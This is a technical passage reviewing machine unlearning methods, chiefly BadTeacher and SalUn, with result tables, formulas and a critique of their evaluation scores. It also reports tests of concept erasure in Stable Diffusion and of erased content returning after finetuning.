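| Network and dataset | Classes removed | Forget accuracy, original | Forget accuracy, BadTeacher | Retain accuracy, retrained | Retain accuracy, UNSIR | Retain accuracy, BadTeacher |
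|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 81.01% | 4.22% | 78.32% | 71.06% | 78.46% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 78.65% | 9.94% | 79.15% | 73.61% | 79.22% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 83.00% | 0% | 78.37% | 75.36% | 77.00% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 20 | 82.84% | 3.90% | 79.73% | 75.38% | 77.78% |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 91.02% | 9.16% | 85.90% | 73.90% | 81.74% |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 79.74% | 5.64% | 85.21% | 80.76% | 77.68% |
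| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 90% | 0% | 78% | 75.76% | 78.22% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 20 | 81.70% | 13.65% | 77% | 76.27% | 76.65% |

BadTeacher kept more accuracy than UNSIR on the remaining classes in seven of the eight tests. The exception was the test that removed two classes from AllCNN, a small convolutional network.

BadTeacher often left some accuracy on the forgotten classes, though. Chundawat and colleagues explain that an untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 10%, and the student learns to do the same. They think this further protects privacy. But a retrained model never predicts a class that was missing from its training data, so by their own standard the accuracy should be zero. The explanation also fails for CIFAR-100, where random guessing would give about 1% but MobileNetV2 still classified 13.65% of the images from 20 removed classes correctly,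 which suggests incomplete forgetting. In *Representation Unlearning* (2026), BadTeacher also left 10.7% accuracy on forgotten CIFAR-100 data. Even a forget accuracy of zero does not mean that the class is permanently forgotten, since *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) recovered much of the accuracy on classes that BadTeacher had removed.

Model owners may also have to remove one class after another. Chundawat and colleagues tested this by removing the rocket class, then mushroom, then lamp, and found hardly any loss of performance as they did so.

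### Cheaper teachers and partly trained ones

A full-sized network seems a wasteful way to produce the incompetent teacher's outputs if they are close to uniform. Using a 34-layer student, Chundawat and colleagues tried replacing the full-sized teacher with either a smaller untrained network or a program that gives every class the same probability and adds some random noise.

| Incompetent teacher | Forget accuracy, rockets | Forget accuracy, mushrooms |
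|---|---|---|
| Untrained ResNet-34 | 1% | 5% |
| Untrained ResNet-18 | 15% | 1% |
| Random generator | 5% | 11% |
| *Retrained model, for comparison* | 4% | 2% |

The results range from 1% to 15% against a target of 4%, so the differences aren't negligible, although the BadTeacher paper calls them that. They also follow no consistent order, since the smaller network did worst on rockets and best on mushrooms. Variation between runs could account for much of the spread. The random generator did reasonably well on rockets, so most of the effect there probably comes from the flat shape of the labels and not from anything specific to an untrained network. On mushrooms, the random generator also lowered retain accuracy to 83.37%, about two points below the other teachers.

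The competent teacher is also optional. *RULER* (2026) adapted BadTeacher to tabular data and used the true labels for the retain set instead of the competent teacher's outputs. The resulting models passed the paper's output tests for all three forget set sizes.

In a more substantial change, the owner first trains the incompetent teacher briefly on some of the retain set. The teacher learns roughly what vehicles look like without training on any rockets, so its predictions for rockets should resemble those of a retrained model. In class forgetting on CIFAR-10, Chundawat and colleagues trained the teacher for two epochs on half of the retain set. Forget accuracy fell from 4.22% to 0% with ResNet-18 and from 9.16% to 0.5% with AllCNN. Retain accuracy on AllCNN rose by two points, to 83.76%. A network trained only on the other nine classes gives the missing class almost no probability, which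 removes the 10% floor.

The evidence on sub-classes is mixed. Training the teacher for one epoch lowered the divergence from the retrained model's outputs from 0.04 to 0.02 on rockets, but raised it from 0.04 to 0.08 on mushrooms. Chundawat and colleagues discuss only the rocket result.

Training the teacher for longer makes it more like the retrained model but takes more compute. At the extreme, the owner would fully retrain the model and not need the student. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* suggests that a modest amount of training is enough. Its later method also uses a teacher, trained until it reaches a chosen accuracy on a set of supporting examples. Varying that accuracy from 30% to 99% made little difference to the final results.

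### How fast it is

Chundawat and colleagues timed class forgetting on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. They report that BadTeacher with an untrained teacher is about 70 times faster than retraining and more than twice as fast as Amnesiac. With a partly trained teacher, it is about 20 times faster than retraining. UNSIR was faster than either version of BadTeacher.

The factor of 70 depends on how long retraining takes. In the sub-class tests, the networks started from pretrained weights and needed only five epochs. Retraining without rockets would take five passes through 49,500 images, or about 247,500 image presentations. BadTeacher makes one pass through the 500 rocket images and 30% of the rest, or 15,350 presentations. That is about 16 times fewer, before counting the time to run the teachers.

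BadTeacher is probably faster than Amnesiac largely because it uses less of the retain set. To forget one CIFAR-10 class, BadTeacher trains on 18,500 images per epoch, while Amnesiac trains on all 50,000, about 2.7 times as many. Random labels don't require the whole retain set, so an owner could also speed up Amnesiac by using less of it, though this might reduce accuracy.

### The zero retrain forgetting score

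An owner who unlearns to avoid retraining has no retrained model to compare with. Chundawat and colleagues therefore proposed the *zero retrain forgetting* (ZRF) score, which compares the unlearned model $M$ with an untrained network instead. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that measures how far two distributions are from their average $m$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(M(x),T_d(x)) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(M(x)\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(T_d(x)\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \frac{M(x)+T_d(x)}{2}$$

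The score is one minus the average divergence over the $n_f$ examples in the forget set:

$$\mathrm{ZRF} = 1 - \frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{i=1}^{n_f}\mathrm{JS}\big(M(x_i),T_d(x_i)\big)$$

A score of 1 means that the model's outputs match the untrained network's. Lower scores mean more definite predictions, whether right or wrong. The ideal is the score of a retrained model, which lies somewhere between the extremes. When that is unavailable, Chundawat and colleagues suggest using the unlearned model's score on a test set. This makes sense for random-sample forgetting, where the forget set resembles the test set, but less so for a forgotten class such as rockets, because a retrained model should be less confident about rockets than about test images of classes it was trained on.

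ZRF is a circular test of BadTeacher, because the method trains the student to match an untrained network on the forget set and ZRF measures how closely it does. ResNet-18 scored 0.87 on rockets before unlearning and 0.99 after. Chundawat and colleagues take the increase as a sign of effective forgetting, but the retrained model scored 0.93, so BadTeacher raised the score twice as much as retraining did. On babies, retraining raised it from 0.84 to 0.87, while BadTeacher raised it to 0.98.

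The scores for images are also hard to reconcile with the formula. If a model puts all its probability on one of 20 classes and the untrained network's output is uniform, the score should be about 0.41 with natural logarithms, or 0.15 with base-2 logarithms, which are needed for the score to range from 0 to 1. Yet the original vision transformer scored 0.91 on rockets, even though it classified 98% of them correctly. Perhaps the program scaled the divergence differently. Comparisons within the table may still be useful, but a score of 0.99 does not necessarily mean that the outputs are nearly uniform.

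ZRF does show how sensitive BadTeacher is to its settings. In an appendix, Chundawat and colleagues removed person 1 from the activity data with different learning rates, using two epochs and 30% of the retain set:

| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | ZRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.13% | 84.01% | 0.71–0.72 |
| BadTeacher, learning rate 0.1 | 82.13% | 72% | 0.96 |
| BadTeacher, learning rate 0.01 | 88.76% | 86.19% | 0.93 |
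| BadTeacher, learning rate 0.001 | 93.95% | 87.75% | 0.72 |
| BadTeacher, learning rate 0.0001 | 100% | 90.4% | 0.59 |

More epochs and more retain data also raised the score. After one epoch at a learning rate of 0.001, the score was 0.62 with a tenth of the retain set and 0.79 with all of it, possibly because an epoch over a larger mixture has more weight updates.

Chundawat and colleagues see this as flexibility, since the owner can choose how random the outputs should be. But they chose the best setting by comparing it with a retrained model, which an owner would not have. Matching the retrained model's ZRF also doesn't guarantee matching its accuracy. Two epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 gave almost exactly the retrained model's ZRF, but a forget accuracy five points too low. Stopping after one epoch gave a forget accuracy of 98.27%, much closer to the retrained model's, even though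 the ZRF of 0.67 was further away.

Later papers have often treated ZRF as a score to maximise. *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Image and Text Classification* takes values near 1 as a sign of effective forgetting, and Cheng and Amiri also mark higher as better. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models* (2024) credits ZRF with guarding against models that merely give wrong or random outputs, but it does so only if too high a score counts as a failure. *LoTUS* (2025) points out that the score must also be calculated on the original model for reference, and proposes a replacement that has a fixed ideal value of zero and doesn't need an untrained network.

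A score near 1 is a more natural goal in speech generation, because a model that has forgotten someone's voice should speak in an arbitrary one. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) adapts ZRF to models that can imitate a speaker from a recording. It compares the voices that the unlearned model produces for forgotten speakers with those a model produces without a recording to imitate.

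## Random labels on selected weights: SalUn

SalUn, short for "saliency unlearning", returns to random hard labels but finetunes only some of the weights. Fan and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2023 and published a revised version at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2024.

Fan and colleagues had two complaints about earlier methods. First, some gave results close to retraining when the forget set was a tenth of the data but did much worse when it was half, and some worked only with carefully chosen settings. Second, methods designed for classifiers failed on image generators, where they either made the other images worse or didn't stop the model from generating the unwanted ones. Fan and colleagues thought that changing fewer weights might help with both problems, because some research suggests that large networks are partly modular, so one part can be changed without disturbing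 the rest. SalUn is named after saliency maps, which use gradients to show which pixels most affect a classifier's output. SalUn uses gradients to rank weights instead.

### The mask and the loss

For a classifier, the procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set, using the true labels and the original model's weights.
2. Select the weights whose gradient is at least as large as a threshold, ignoring its sign. The default threshold is the median, which selects half of them.
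3. Give each forget example a random label other than its own.
4. Finetune on the relabelled forget set and the retain set together, changing only the selected weights.

The *saliency mask* $m$ has a one for each weight that may change and a zero for each that may not:

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |g_i| \ge \gamma \\ 0 & \text{if } |g_i| < \gamma \end{cases} \qquad\text{where}\qquad g = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[H(y,p_\theta(x))\big]\Big|_{\theta=\theta_o}$$

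Here $\gamma$ is the threshold, $\theta_o$ the original model's weights, and $p_\theta(x)$ the model's probabilities for image $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. Finetuning then reduces this loss:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f,\;\tilde y\neq y}\big[H(\tilde y,p_\theta(x))\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[H(y,p_\theta(x))\big]$$

The first term trains the model on the random wrong labels $\tilde y$, and the second preserves its performance on the retain set. Each step multiplies the gradient by the mask before it updates the weights, with learning rate $\eta$:

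$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(m \odot \nabla_\theta L\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Both the formula and the pseudocode exclude the true label from the draw, as Amnesiac does.

A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the retain set, the opposite effect of a larger $\lambda$ in the general recipe. The pseudocode pools the forget and retain sets into one dataset, as Amnesiac does. If every example counts equally, $\alpha$ is effectively 9 when the forget set is a tenth of the data. Fan and colleagues list no value of $\alpha$ among their settings for classifiers.

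Suppose a model has four weights, whose gradients on the forget set are 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.01. The median of their absolute values is 0.175. Only the first and third gradients exceed it, so the mask is (1, 0, 1, 0). If the gradients after relabelling are −0.6, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.06 and the third by 0.02. The second weight doesn't change, even though its new gradient is larger than the third's, because the mask is based on the gradients under the old labels.

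(The text of the paper describes the threshold as the median of the gradient vector, which must mean the median of the absolute values. With the signs included, the median would usually be close to zero and nearly every weight would pass.)

The mask does not change the labels, so if the random label for a cat is "ship", SalUn trains the model towards "ship" as Amnesiac would. The mask also applies to updates from the retain set, so when relabelling damages the model's predictions for other images, finetuning can repair them only by changing the same selected weights.

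Updating only the selected weights does not save time either, because the training program still computes the whole gradient and then discards part of it. On CIFAR-10, SalUn took 2.66 minutes and plain random labelling took 2.64.

A small number of images may determine much of the mask, because images that the original model already fits well produce almost no gradient. When the model gives an image's correct class a probability of 0.5, the gradient on that class's score is about 500 times as large as when the probability is 0.999. The selected weights may therefore be the ones that matter most for the images the model learned least well.

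### Results on CIFAR-10

In their main experiment, Fan and colleagues removed a random tenth or a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images from ResNet-18. The results, averaged over ten runs, show where SalUn stood in 2023. As before, the attack column shows the share of the forget set judged unused in training:

| Removed | Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack | Average gap |
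|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Retrained | 94.76% | 100% | 94.26% | 12.88% | 0 |
| 10% | Random labels | 92.39% | 99.67% | 92.83% | 37.36% | 7.15 |
| 10% | SalUn | 97.15% | 99.62% | 93.93% | 14.39% | 1.15 |
| 10% | SalUn, soft threshold | 95.81% | 99.74% | 93.44% | 19.49% | 2.19 |
| 50% | Retrained | 92.09% | 100% | 91.72% | 19.29% | 0 |
| 50% | Random labels | 95.20% | 99.55% | 91.31% | 41.95% | 6.65 |
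| 50% | SalUn | 92.25% | 94.28% | 89.29% | 16.99% | 2.65 |
| 50% | SalUn, soft threshold | 96.59% | 99.62% | 91.82% | 31.50% | 4.30 |

At 10%, SalUn's average gap to the retrained model was six points smaller than that of plain random labelling, and 5.7 of those points came from the attack score. Random labelling made far too many of the forgotten images look unused, while SalUn's score was close to the retrained model's. The average gap on the three accuracies alone was nearly the same for both methods, at 1.03 points for SalUn and 1.38 for random labelling.

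Random labelling also lowered forget accuracy 2.37 points too far, while SalUn left it 2.39 points too high. So SalUn may have come closer on the attack partly because it changed the model's predictions less. A lower learning rate or fewer epochs might have moved plain random labelling in the same direction.

When SalUn had to forget half the data, its retain accuracy fell substantially, to 94.28%. Averaged over the three accuracies, plain random labelling was now closer to retraining, with a gap of 1.32 points against SalUn's 2.77. The paper's abstract mentions a "0.2% gap" to exact unlearning on CIFAR-10, which seems to refer only to forget accuracy in this test, where the difference was 0.16 points.

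SalUn had the smallest average gap of all the methods in both tests. In an appendix test that removed 40% of the data, however, its average gap was 2.78 points, slightly larger than the 2.62 points for boundary expanding, which trains the forget set towards an extra class. SalUn did better when Fan and colleagues removed half the data in five rounds of 10%, finishing with an average gap of 1.75 points and a retain accuracy of 100%.

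The advantage over random labels was large in some of the other tests and very small in others. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and VGG-16 is another image network. These are the average gaps:

| Test | Random labels | SalUn | SalUn, soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one class removed | 3.20 | 0.56 | 1.29 |
| SVHN, 10% removed | 3.23 | 0.53 | 1.10 |
| SVHN, 20% removed | 0.89 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
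| CIFAR-100, 10% removed | 20.20 | 7.54 | 8.76 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% removed | 15.90 | 5.00 | 8.00 |
| VGG-16, 10% removed | 1.75 | 1.29 | 0.94 |

The difference was greatest on CIFAR-100, where random labelling forgot far too much. When a tenth of the images were to be forgotten, it lowered accuracy on them to 44.97%, compared with 73.53% for the retrained model and 72.47% for SalUn. However, the attack classified 70.79% of the forget set as unused after SalUn, compared with 51.00% for the retrained model, and SalUn's test accuracy was more than six points below the retrained model's. On Tiny ImageNet, SalUn's average gap was 6.10 points.

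The class-forgetting result may depend on how Fan and colleagues drew the random labels. After plain random labelling, the model still classified 10.67% of the removed CIFAR-10 class correctly. As in the tests by Golatkar and colleagues, this suggests that the random labels could include the true one. After SalUn, whose formula excludes the true label, the model classified only 0.09% correctly. If the two methods drew their labels differently, some of the improvement from 3.20 to 0.56 points did not come from the mask.

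### How much the mask contributes

Fan and colleagues tested the mask separately by adding it to four methods, and the average gap shrank each time. One of the four, influence unlearning, estimates how the weights would differ without the forget set and adjusts them to match.

| Method | 10% removed, no mask | 10% removed, with mask | 50% removed, no mask | 50% removed, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
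| Finetuning on the retain set | 3.78 | 2.37 | 6.79 | 3.99 |
| Random labels | 7.15 | 1.15 | 6.65 | 2.65 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.12 | 4.06 | 7.15 | 5.16 |
| Influence unlearning | 4.06 | 3.57 | 5.36 | 4.94 |

(In the original version of this comparison, the 50% entry for random labels is 4.95. The accuracies behind it are identical to those for 10%, so it looks like a copying error. The 6.65 here comes from the paper's main results.)

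The finetuning results suggest that more than the mask changed. Finetuning on the retain set should alter the model less with half the weights frozen. Yet when 10% of the data was to be forgotten, retain accuracy fell from 99.88% without the mask to 96.06% with it, and test accuracy fell from 94.06% to 89.89%. A higher learning rate would explain these drops better than the mask does. If the learning rates differed, the comparison can't separate the effect of the mask from that of the new settings.

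In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) used random labels to remove each CIFAR-10 class in turn from ResNet-18. They compared SalUn's mask, a random mask of the same size, and no mask, keeping the loss, learning rate and number of epochs the same. Forget accuracy fell to zero in all three cases.

They then checked whether the network could still recognise the class internally. They averaged the values that the network computes just before its final layer for five images of the forgotten class. If other images of that class lie close to the average, the network still represents the class as a group. This test recovered 93.2% of the images after SalUn, 93.9% with the random mask and 93.6% without a mask, compared with 41.5% on a retrained model. Changing the share of selected weights between 10%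 and 70% did not give SalUn's mask a consistent advantage either.

This is probably because the gradients are concentrated in the later layers. Habbati and colleagues found that these layers already contained about 92% of the squared gradient before any masking, so every version of the method made most of its changes there, whichever individual weights it selected.

They also conclude that the masks are not very specific to the class being forgotten, because masks for different classes overlap. This is less convincing, because the overlap is only slightly above chance and the masks could well be specific to their classes. The reported overlap of 0.397 means that two masks share about 57% of their selected weights, while two random selections of half the weights would share 50%. The recovery results are much stronger evidence against the mask, although they apply only to forgetting whole classes.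 SalUn's largest published gains on CIFAR-10 were in the attack score for random-sample forgetting, which this experiment did not test.

### Choosing the settings

SalUn has one more setting than plain random labelling, the *sparsity* ratio, which is the share of weights that stay fixed. Fan and colleagues searched sparsity ratios from 0.1 to 0.9 and learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.05. They also ran random labelling for ten epochs and searched its learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1. They don't state how they chose the best combination. If they chose it by closeness to the retrained model, an owner could not repeat the search, which is also a problem with BadTeacher.

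The settings can matter more than the method. In the first round of the repeated-removal experiment, plain finetuning on the retain set lowered forget accuracy to 88.62%, compared with 99.37% in the main experiment, although both removed a tenth of the data.

SalUn forgot too little when sparsity was too high, because few weights could change, and over-forgot when it was too low. A sparsity of 50% was a reasonable compromise for CIFAR-10, but the best value rose with the size of the forget set. Fan and colleagues explain that a larger forget set has more influence on the model, so fewer weights should be allowed to change.

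The soft-threshold variant avoids choosing the weights in advance. It allows all of them to change but adds a penalty, with strength $\mu$, for the total distance from the original weights:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) + \mu \sum_i |\theta_i - \theta_{o,i}|$$

After each ordinary gradient step, the program moves every weight back towards its original value by a fixed amount, stopping if it gets there, so only the larger changes remain. If that amount is 0.01, a weight that has risen by 0.03 ends up 0.02 above its original value, while one that has fallen by 0.004 returns to it exactly. Fan and colleagues got better results by weakening the penalty as finetuning went on.

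The SalUn paper reports that the soft version does not outperform the fixed mask in practice, and suggests that it may not keep enough weights exactly at their original values. The first claim is true of the main CIFAR-10 experiment but not of VGG-16, where the soft version came closer to retraining than the fixed mask did when 10%, 20% or 30% of the data was removed.

### Relabelling in an image generator

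An image generator has no list of classes, so the prompt takes the place of the label. SalUn works on *diffusion models*, which start with random noise and remove it over many steps. At each step, the network takes the noisy image and the prompt and predicts which part of the image is noise. To train it, the program adds known noise $\epsilon$ to a real image and reduces the squared error of the prediction:

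$$L_{\text{noise}}(\theta;D) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c)\big\|^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the image with the noise of step $t$ added, $c$ is the prompt or class name, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. SalUn builds its mask from the gradient of this loss on the forget set, in the same way as for a classifier. Finetuning then uses

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\in D_f,\;c'\neq c}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c') - \epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)\big\|^2 + \beta\,L_{\text{noise}}(\theta;D_r)$$

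where $c'$ is a different prompt and $\beta$ is the weight on the retain set. Suppose the model must forget aeroplanes. The program adds noise to a picture of an aeroplane and runs the network on it twice, once with "aeroplane" as the prompt and once with "car". The first term makes the two noise predictions more alike. The aim is that a user who later asks for an aeroplane gets what the model would have drawn for a car.

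The paper's verbal description of relabelling differs from its formula. It describes pairing the forgotten prompt with a "misaligned" image, which would mean training the model to draw cars when the prompt is "aeroplane", the direct equivalent of a wrong hard label. In the formula, the image is still an aeroplane and the target is the model's own prediction for another prompt. The formula resembles BadTeacher in this respect.

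The formula also uses the current weights for both predictions, so finetuning could reduce the first term by making the "car" prediction more like the "aeroplane" one, when the aim is the reverse. The retain loss works against this by training the model to keep drawing cars correctly. Treating the "car" prediction as a fixed target would prevent the problem, but the formula doesn't show that.

Fan and colleagues first used the simpler methods to try to make a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 forget the class "aeroplane". Gradient ascent and plain random labelling degraded the images of other classes, while a model finetuned on the retain set still generated aeroplanes. A retrained model generated unrelated images for "aeroplane" and normal images for the other classes.

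The choice of weights seemed to matter more in image generation than in classifiers. With a random mask in place of SalUn's, the model sometimes produced noise for "aeroplane" and drew other classes less well, though the evidence for this is a small set of sample images. At 90% sparsity the model still drew aeroplanes, and at 10% it forgot them but its other images got worse.

Fan and colleagues measured image quality with the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and a lower score is better. On CIFAR-10, the FID was 11.21 for SalUn, 11.69 for the retrained model and 17.37 for Erased Stable Diffusion, a method for removing concepts from image generators. SalUn needed 1,000 training iterations, while retraining needed 80,000.

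### Objects and nudity in Stable Diffusion

The larger experiments used Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. In one of them, Fan and colleagues removed each class of Imagenette, ten easily distinguished types of object such as churches and golf balls. They used another network to check whether images generated for the forgotten class still showed it. Unlearning accuracy is the share that did not, and the FID is for the other classes:

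| Method | Average unlearning accuracy | Average FID |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 99.82% | 1.22 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 99.40% | 1.49 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 42.54% | 1.30 |

SalUn and Erased Stable Diffusion removed the classes almost equally well. SalUn had slightly better image quality on average, although not for every class. For tench, a kind of fish, SalUn's FID was 2.53 and Erased Stable Diffusion's was 1.22. Fan and colleagues write that Forget-Me-Not had the lowest FID, but SalUn has the lowest average FID in their own results.

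An unlearning accuracy near 100% shows only that the network checking the images didn't recognise the object. A meaningless pattern and a good picture of something else would both count as successes. Retraining Stable Diffusion was too expensive, so there is no retrained model for comparing what the forgotten prompts should produce. The prompts were "an image of" followed by the class name, so the results are weak evidence about prompts that describe the object in other words.

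The nudity experiment moves further from the original idea of removing training data. Fan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion itself to generate a forget set of 800 images from the prompt "a photo of a nude person" and a retain set of 800 images of people wearing clothes. They then trained the model to treat the nude prompt like the clothed one, so the replacement label was chosen deliberately rather than at random.

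The SalUn paper generated images from I2P, a published collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and counted the exposed body parts that an automatic detector found. SalUn's model produced the fewest in every category. Erased Stable Diffusion came second, but produced many more exposed breasts than SalUn. This is a harder test than Imagenette because the prompts differ from the one used for unlearning. But it did not include deliberate attempts to get around the unlearning or any further training of the model afterwards.

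### Whether the erasure lasts

Later evaluations have found that erased content often comes back when someone finetunes the model again, even for an unrelated purpose. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested this with seven methods on Stable Diffusion. After they used SalUn to remove 100 celebrities, a face classifier still recognised them in 36% of images generated from their names. After they finetuned the model on pictures of other celebrities, this rose to 94%.

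SalUn at first removed the character Iron Man completely, but he reappeared in 10% of images after finetuning. In the tests on unsafe content and on three kinds of object at once, SalUn had removed little even before finetuning. This is a much poorer result than in the SalUn paper, although the tasks and settings were different. However, Suriyakumar and colleagues found that SalUn did not have a related fault, in which a finetuned model draws an erased object when prompted for something else.

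Other unlearning methods share this problem with SalUn. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a study by George and colleagues in which finetuning on arbitrary concepts revived erased content in every method examined.

How much of an erased concept returns after finetuning depends on the new training data. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports tests with a painting style that SalUn had erased. Little of the style returned after finetuning on pictures in one other style, but most of it returned after finetuning on a random selection of the remaining data. In the second case, much less of the style returned with the competing method.

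In the same tests, when SalUn was given erasure requests one after another, some styles it had already erased partly returned. It removed hardly any styles when it had to erase six at once. One suggested reason is that the gradients for different styles partly cancel when SalUn averages them to build the mask, so important weights fall below the threshold and stay fixed.

Image quality also fell for ordinary scenes outside the retain data, even though SalUn had the best average accuracy on the concepts in the benchmark. The retain loss preserves what the owner includes in the retain data, which cannot cover everything a general image generator can draw. These comparisons come from the developers of a rival method, so they need some caution, but Suriyakumar and colleagues also found, independently, that erased content returned.

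*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) tested unlearning methods for image generators on 33 concepts from six perspectives and found that no method was best in all six. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) add in *eval-unlearn* that published results are hard to compare because researchers use such different data, measures and settings. Their library runs the same tests on twelve methods, but SalUn is not one of them.

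## What each kind of label asks the model to predict

A single image is enough to compare the targets that Amnesiac, BadTeacher and SalUn set for a classifier.

### The first push on one image

Suppose a ten-class model is given a picture of a cat from the forget set and assigns a probability of 0.99 to cat and 1/900 (about 0.001) to each of the other nine classes. The gradient on each score is the predicted probability minus the target, and a positive gradient lowers the score. The table also gives the cat probability after 40 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, assuming the ten scores can move freely. In a real network the scores depend on weights shared with every other image, so these figures are useful only for comparing the rows.

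| Target for the cat image | Gradient on cat | Gradient on the other classes | Cat after 40 steps | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label, gradient reversed (gradient ascent) | +0.01 | −0.001 each | 0.99 | None |
| "Truck" every time | +0.99 | −0.999 on truck, +0.001 on the rest | 0.44 | Truck 1 |
| New wrong label at each step, on average | +0.99 | −0.11 each | 0.66 | Cat 0, others 1/9 |
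| Uniform soft label | +0.89 | −0.099 each | 0.73 | 1/10 each |

In this example, gradient ascent and the average of the nine wrong labels push the scores in exactly the same direction, but the wrong labels push 99 times as hard. As the cat probability $p$ falls, the push from the wrong labels shrinks in proportion to $p$, while the push from gradient ascent grows with $1-p$ and eventually becomes the stronger of the two. Gradient ascent therefore hardly changes a confident model at first and later diverges, whereas relabelling makes most of its changes early.

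The label "truck" changes the model's answer soonest, because it lowers the cat score and raises the truck score at almost the same rate. Truck overtakes cat after about 40 steps, when each has a probability of roughly 0.45. If the label cycles through the nine wrong classes, cat stays the most likely class until its probability drops to 0.1, which takes about 140 steps.

With an exactly uniform target, cat remains the most probable class, since its probability approaches 0.1 from above. The model could still classify the image correctly while losing nearly all its confidence. This may partly explain why BadTeacher came close to the retrained model's accuracy on baby images but had a much lower attack score.

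### Where each target leads

To find the end points, suppose the program draws a new label for the image at every step and picks class $k$ with probability $q_k$. The average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(\tilde y,p)\big] = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Only the divergence depends on the model, and it is smallest when $p$ equals $q$. If training reaches this minimum, the model's output is the average of the labels it has trained on.

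If the label is always "truck", the average label puts all the probability on truck, and the model approaches certainty in a wrong answer. It never reaches certainty, because the softmax gives exactly 1 only for an infinite score, so the gradient keeps shrinking without reaching zero. If the program redraws the label from the nine wrong classes each time, the model's probabilities approach 0 for cat and 1/9 for each of the others. Its average loss cannot fall below $\log 9$, about 2.20, because no model can predict a random draw. Drawing from all ten classes, as some variants of Amnesiac do, leads to 1/10 for each class. This gives the same average gradient as the uniform soft label, but individual updates vary much more.

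Whether the draw can include the true label matters even more when there are only two classes. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) analyses random labelling without retain data in a two-class model, with labels drawn from both classes. The average loss is then lowest when the model gives each class a probability of one half. If the draw excluded the true label, every example to be forgotten would get the one wrong label, and the model would learn to predict it with certainty.

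Amnesiac and SalUn usually fall between the fixed and the redrawn case. SalUn's pseudocode relabels the forget set once, before finetuning, so each image keeps its wrong label throughout. A network that trained for long enough could memorise these labels. In the first few epochs, though, it more easily learns what the relabelled cats have in common, which is that they can have any label except "cat". The copies in the Amnesiac rule for selected examples have a similar effect. For example, an image with three copies labelled "truck", "ship" and "frog" has an average target of one third on each class.

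SalUn's mask may limit how closely the model can fit the wrong labels, but it doesn't change which prediction has the lowest loss, so SalUn trains the model toward the same prediction as Amnesiac.

BadTeacher trains the model to predict the output of one particular untrained network, which is only approximately uniform. Chundawat and colleagues set the distillation temperature, a divisor that can flatten both networks' outputs, to 1, so the student copies the teacher's probabilities unchanged. Small differences between these probabilities can matter because accuracy depends only on which class has the largest. If the teacher gave frog 0.11 and every other class slightly less for most of the cat images to be forgotten, a student that copied it perfectly would classify most of them as frogs. If the teacher slightly favoured cat instead, the student would classify most of them as cats, and the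 owner might conclude that unlearning had failed.

### What the retrained model would predict

For random-sample forgetting, none of these end points matches a retrained model. A model retrained without a tenth of CIFAR-10 still classifies about 95% of the removed images correctly, so it probably assigns a high cat probability to a typical removed cat image. The relabelled model's cat probability starts above the retrained model's and, if finetuning continues, ends far below it.

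*FaLW* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the original model should give a forgotten example's true class at least as much probability as the retrained model does. Let $\theta_o$ be the weights that minimise the loss on all the data and $\theta_*$ the weights that minimise it without that example. If $\theta_o$ gave the true class less probability, it would have the higher loss on the example. Then $\theta_*$ would have a lower total loss on all the data, since it already has the lowest loss on the rest, which contradicts the choice of $\theta_o$. The proof assumes that both training runs find the true minimum, which is not guaranteed for a neural network. When the owner removes many examples, the same reasoning applies only to their total loss, so individual images can be exceptions.

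How much unlearning should lower forget accuracy depends on the images. *Challenging Forgets* compared a random 1% of CIFAR-10 with a 1% chosen to be as hard as possible to unlearn. The retrained model misclassified 5.85% of the random set and none of the chosen set. A membership inference attack also classified every image in the chosen set as training data, although the model had not been trained on them. For such a set, the correct forget accuracy is 100%, and any drop is over-forgetting.

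Wrong labels are better suited to class forgetting. A model retrained without cats never predicts cat, so its cat probability should be close to 0. Training on labels drawn from the nine wrong classes pushes the probability toward that value. A uniform target gives cat a probability of 0.1, which is too high for removing a class.

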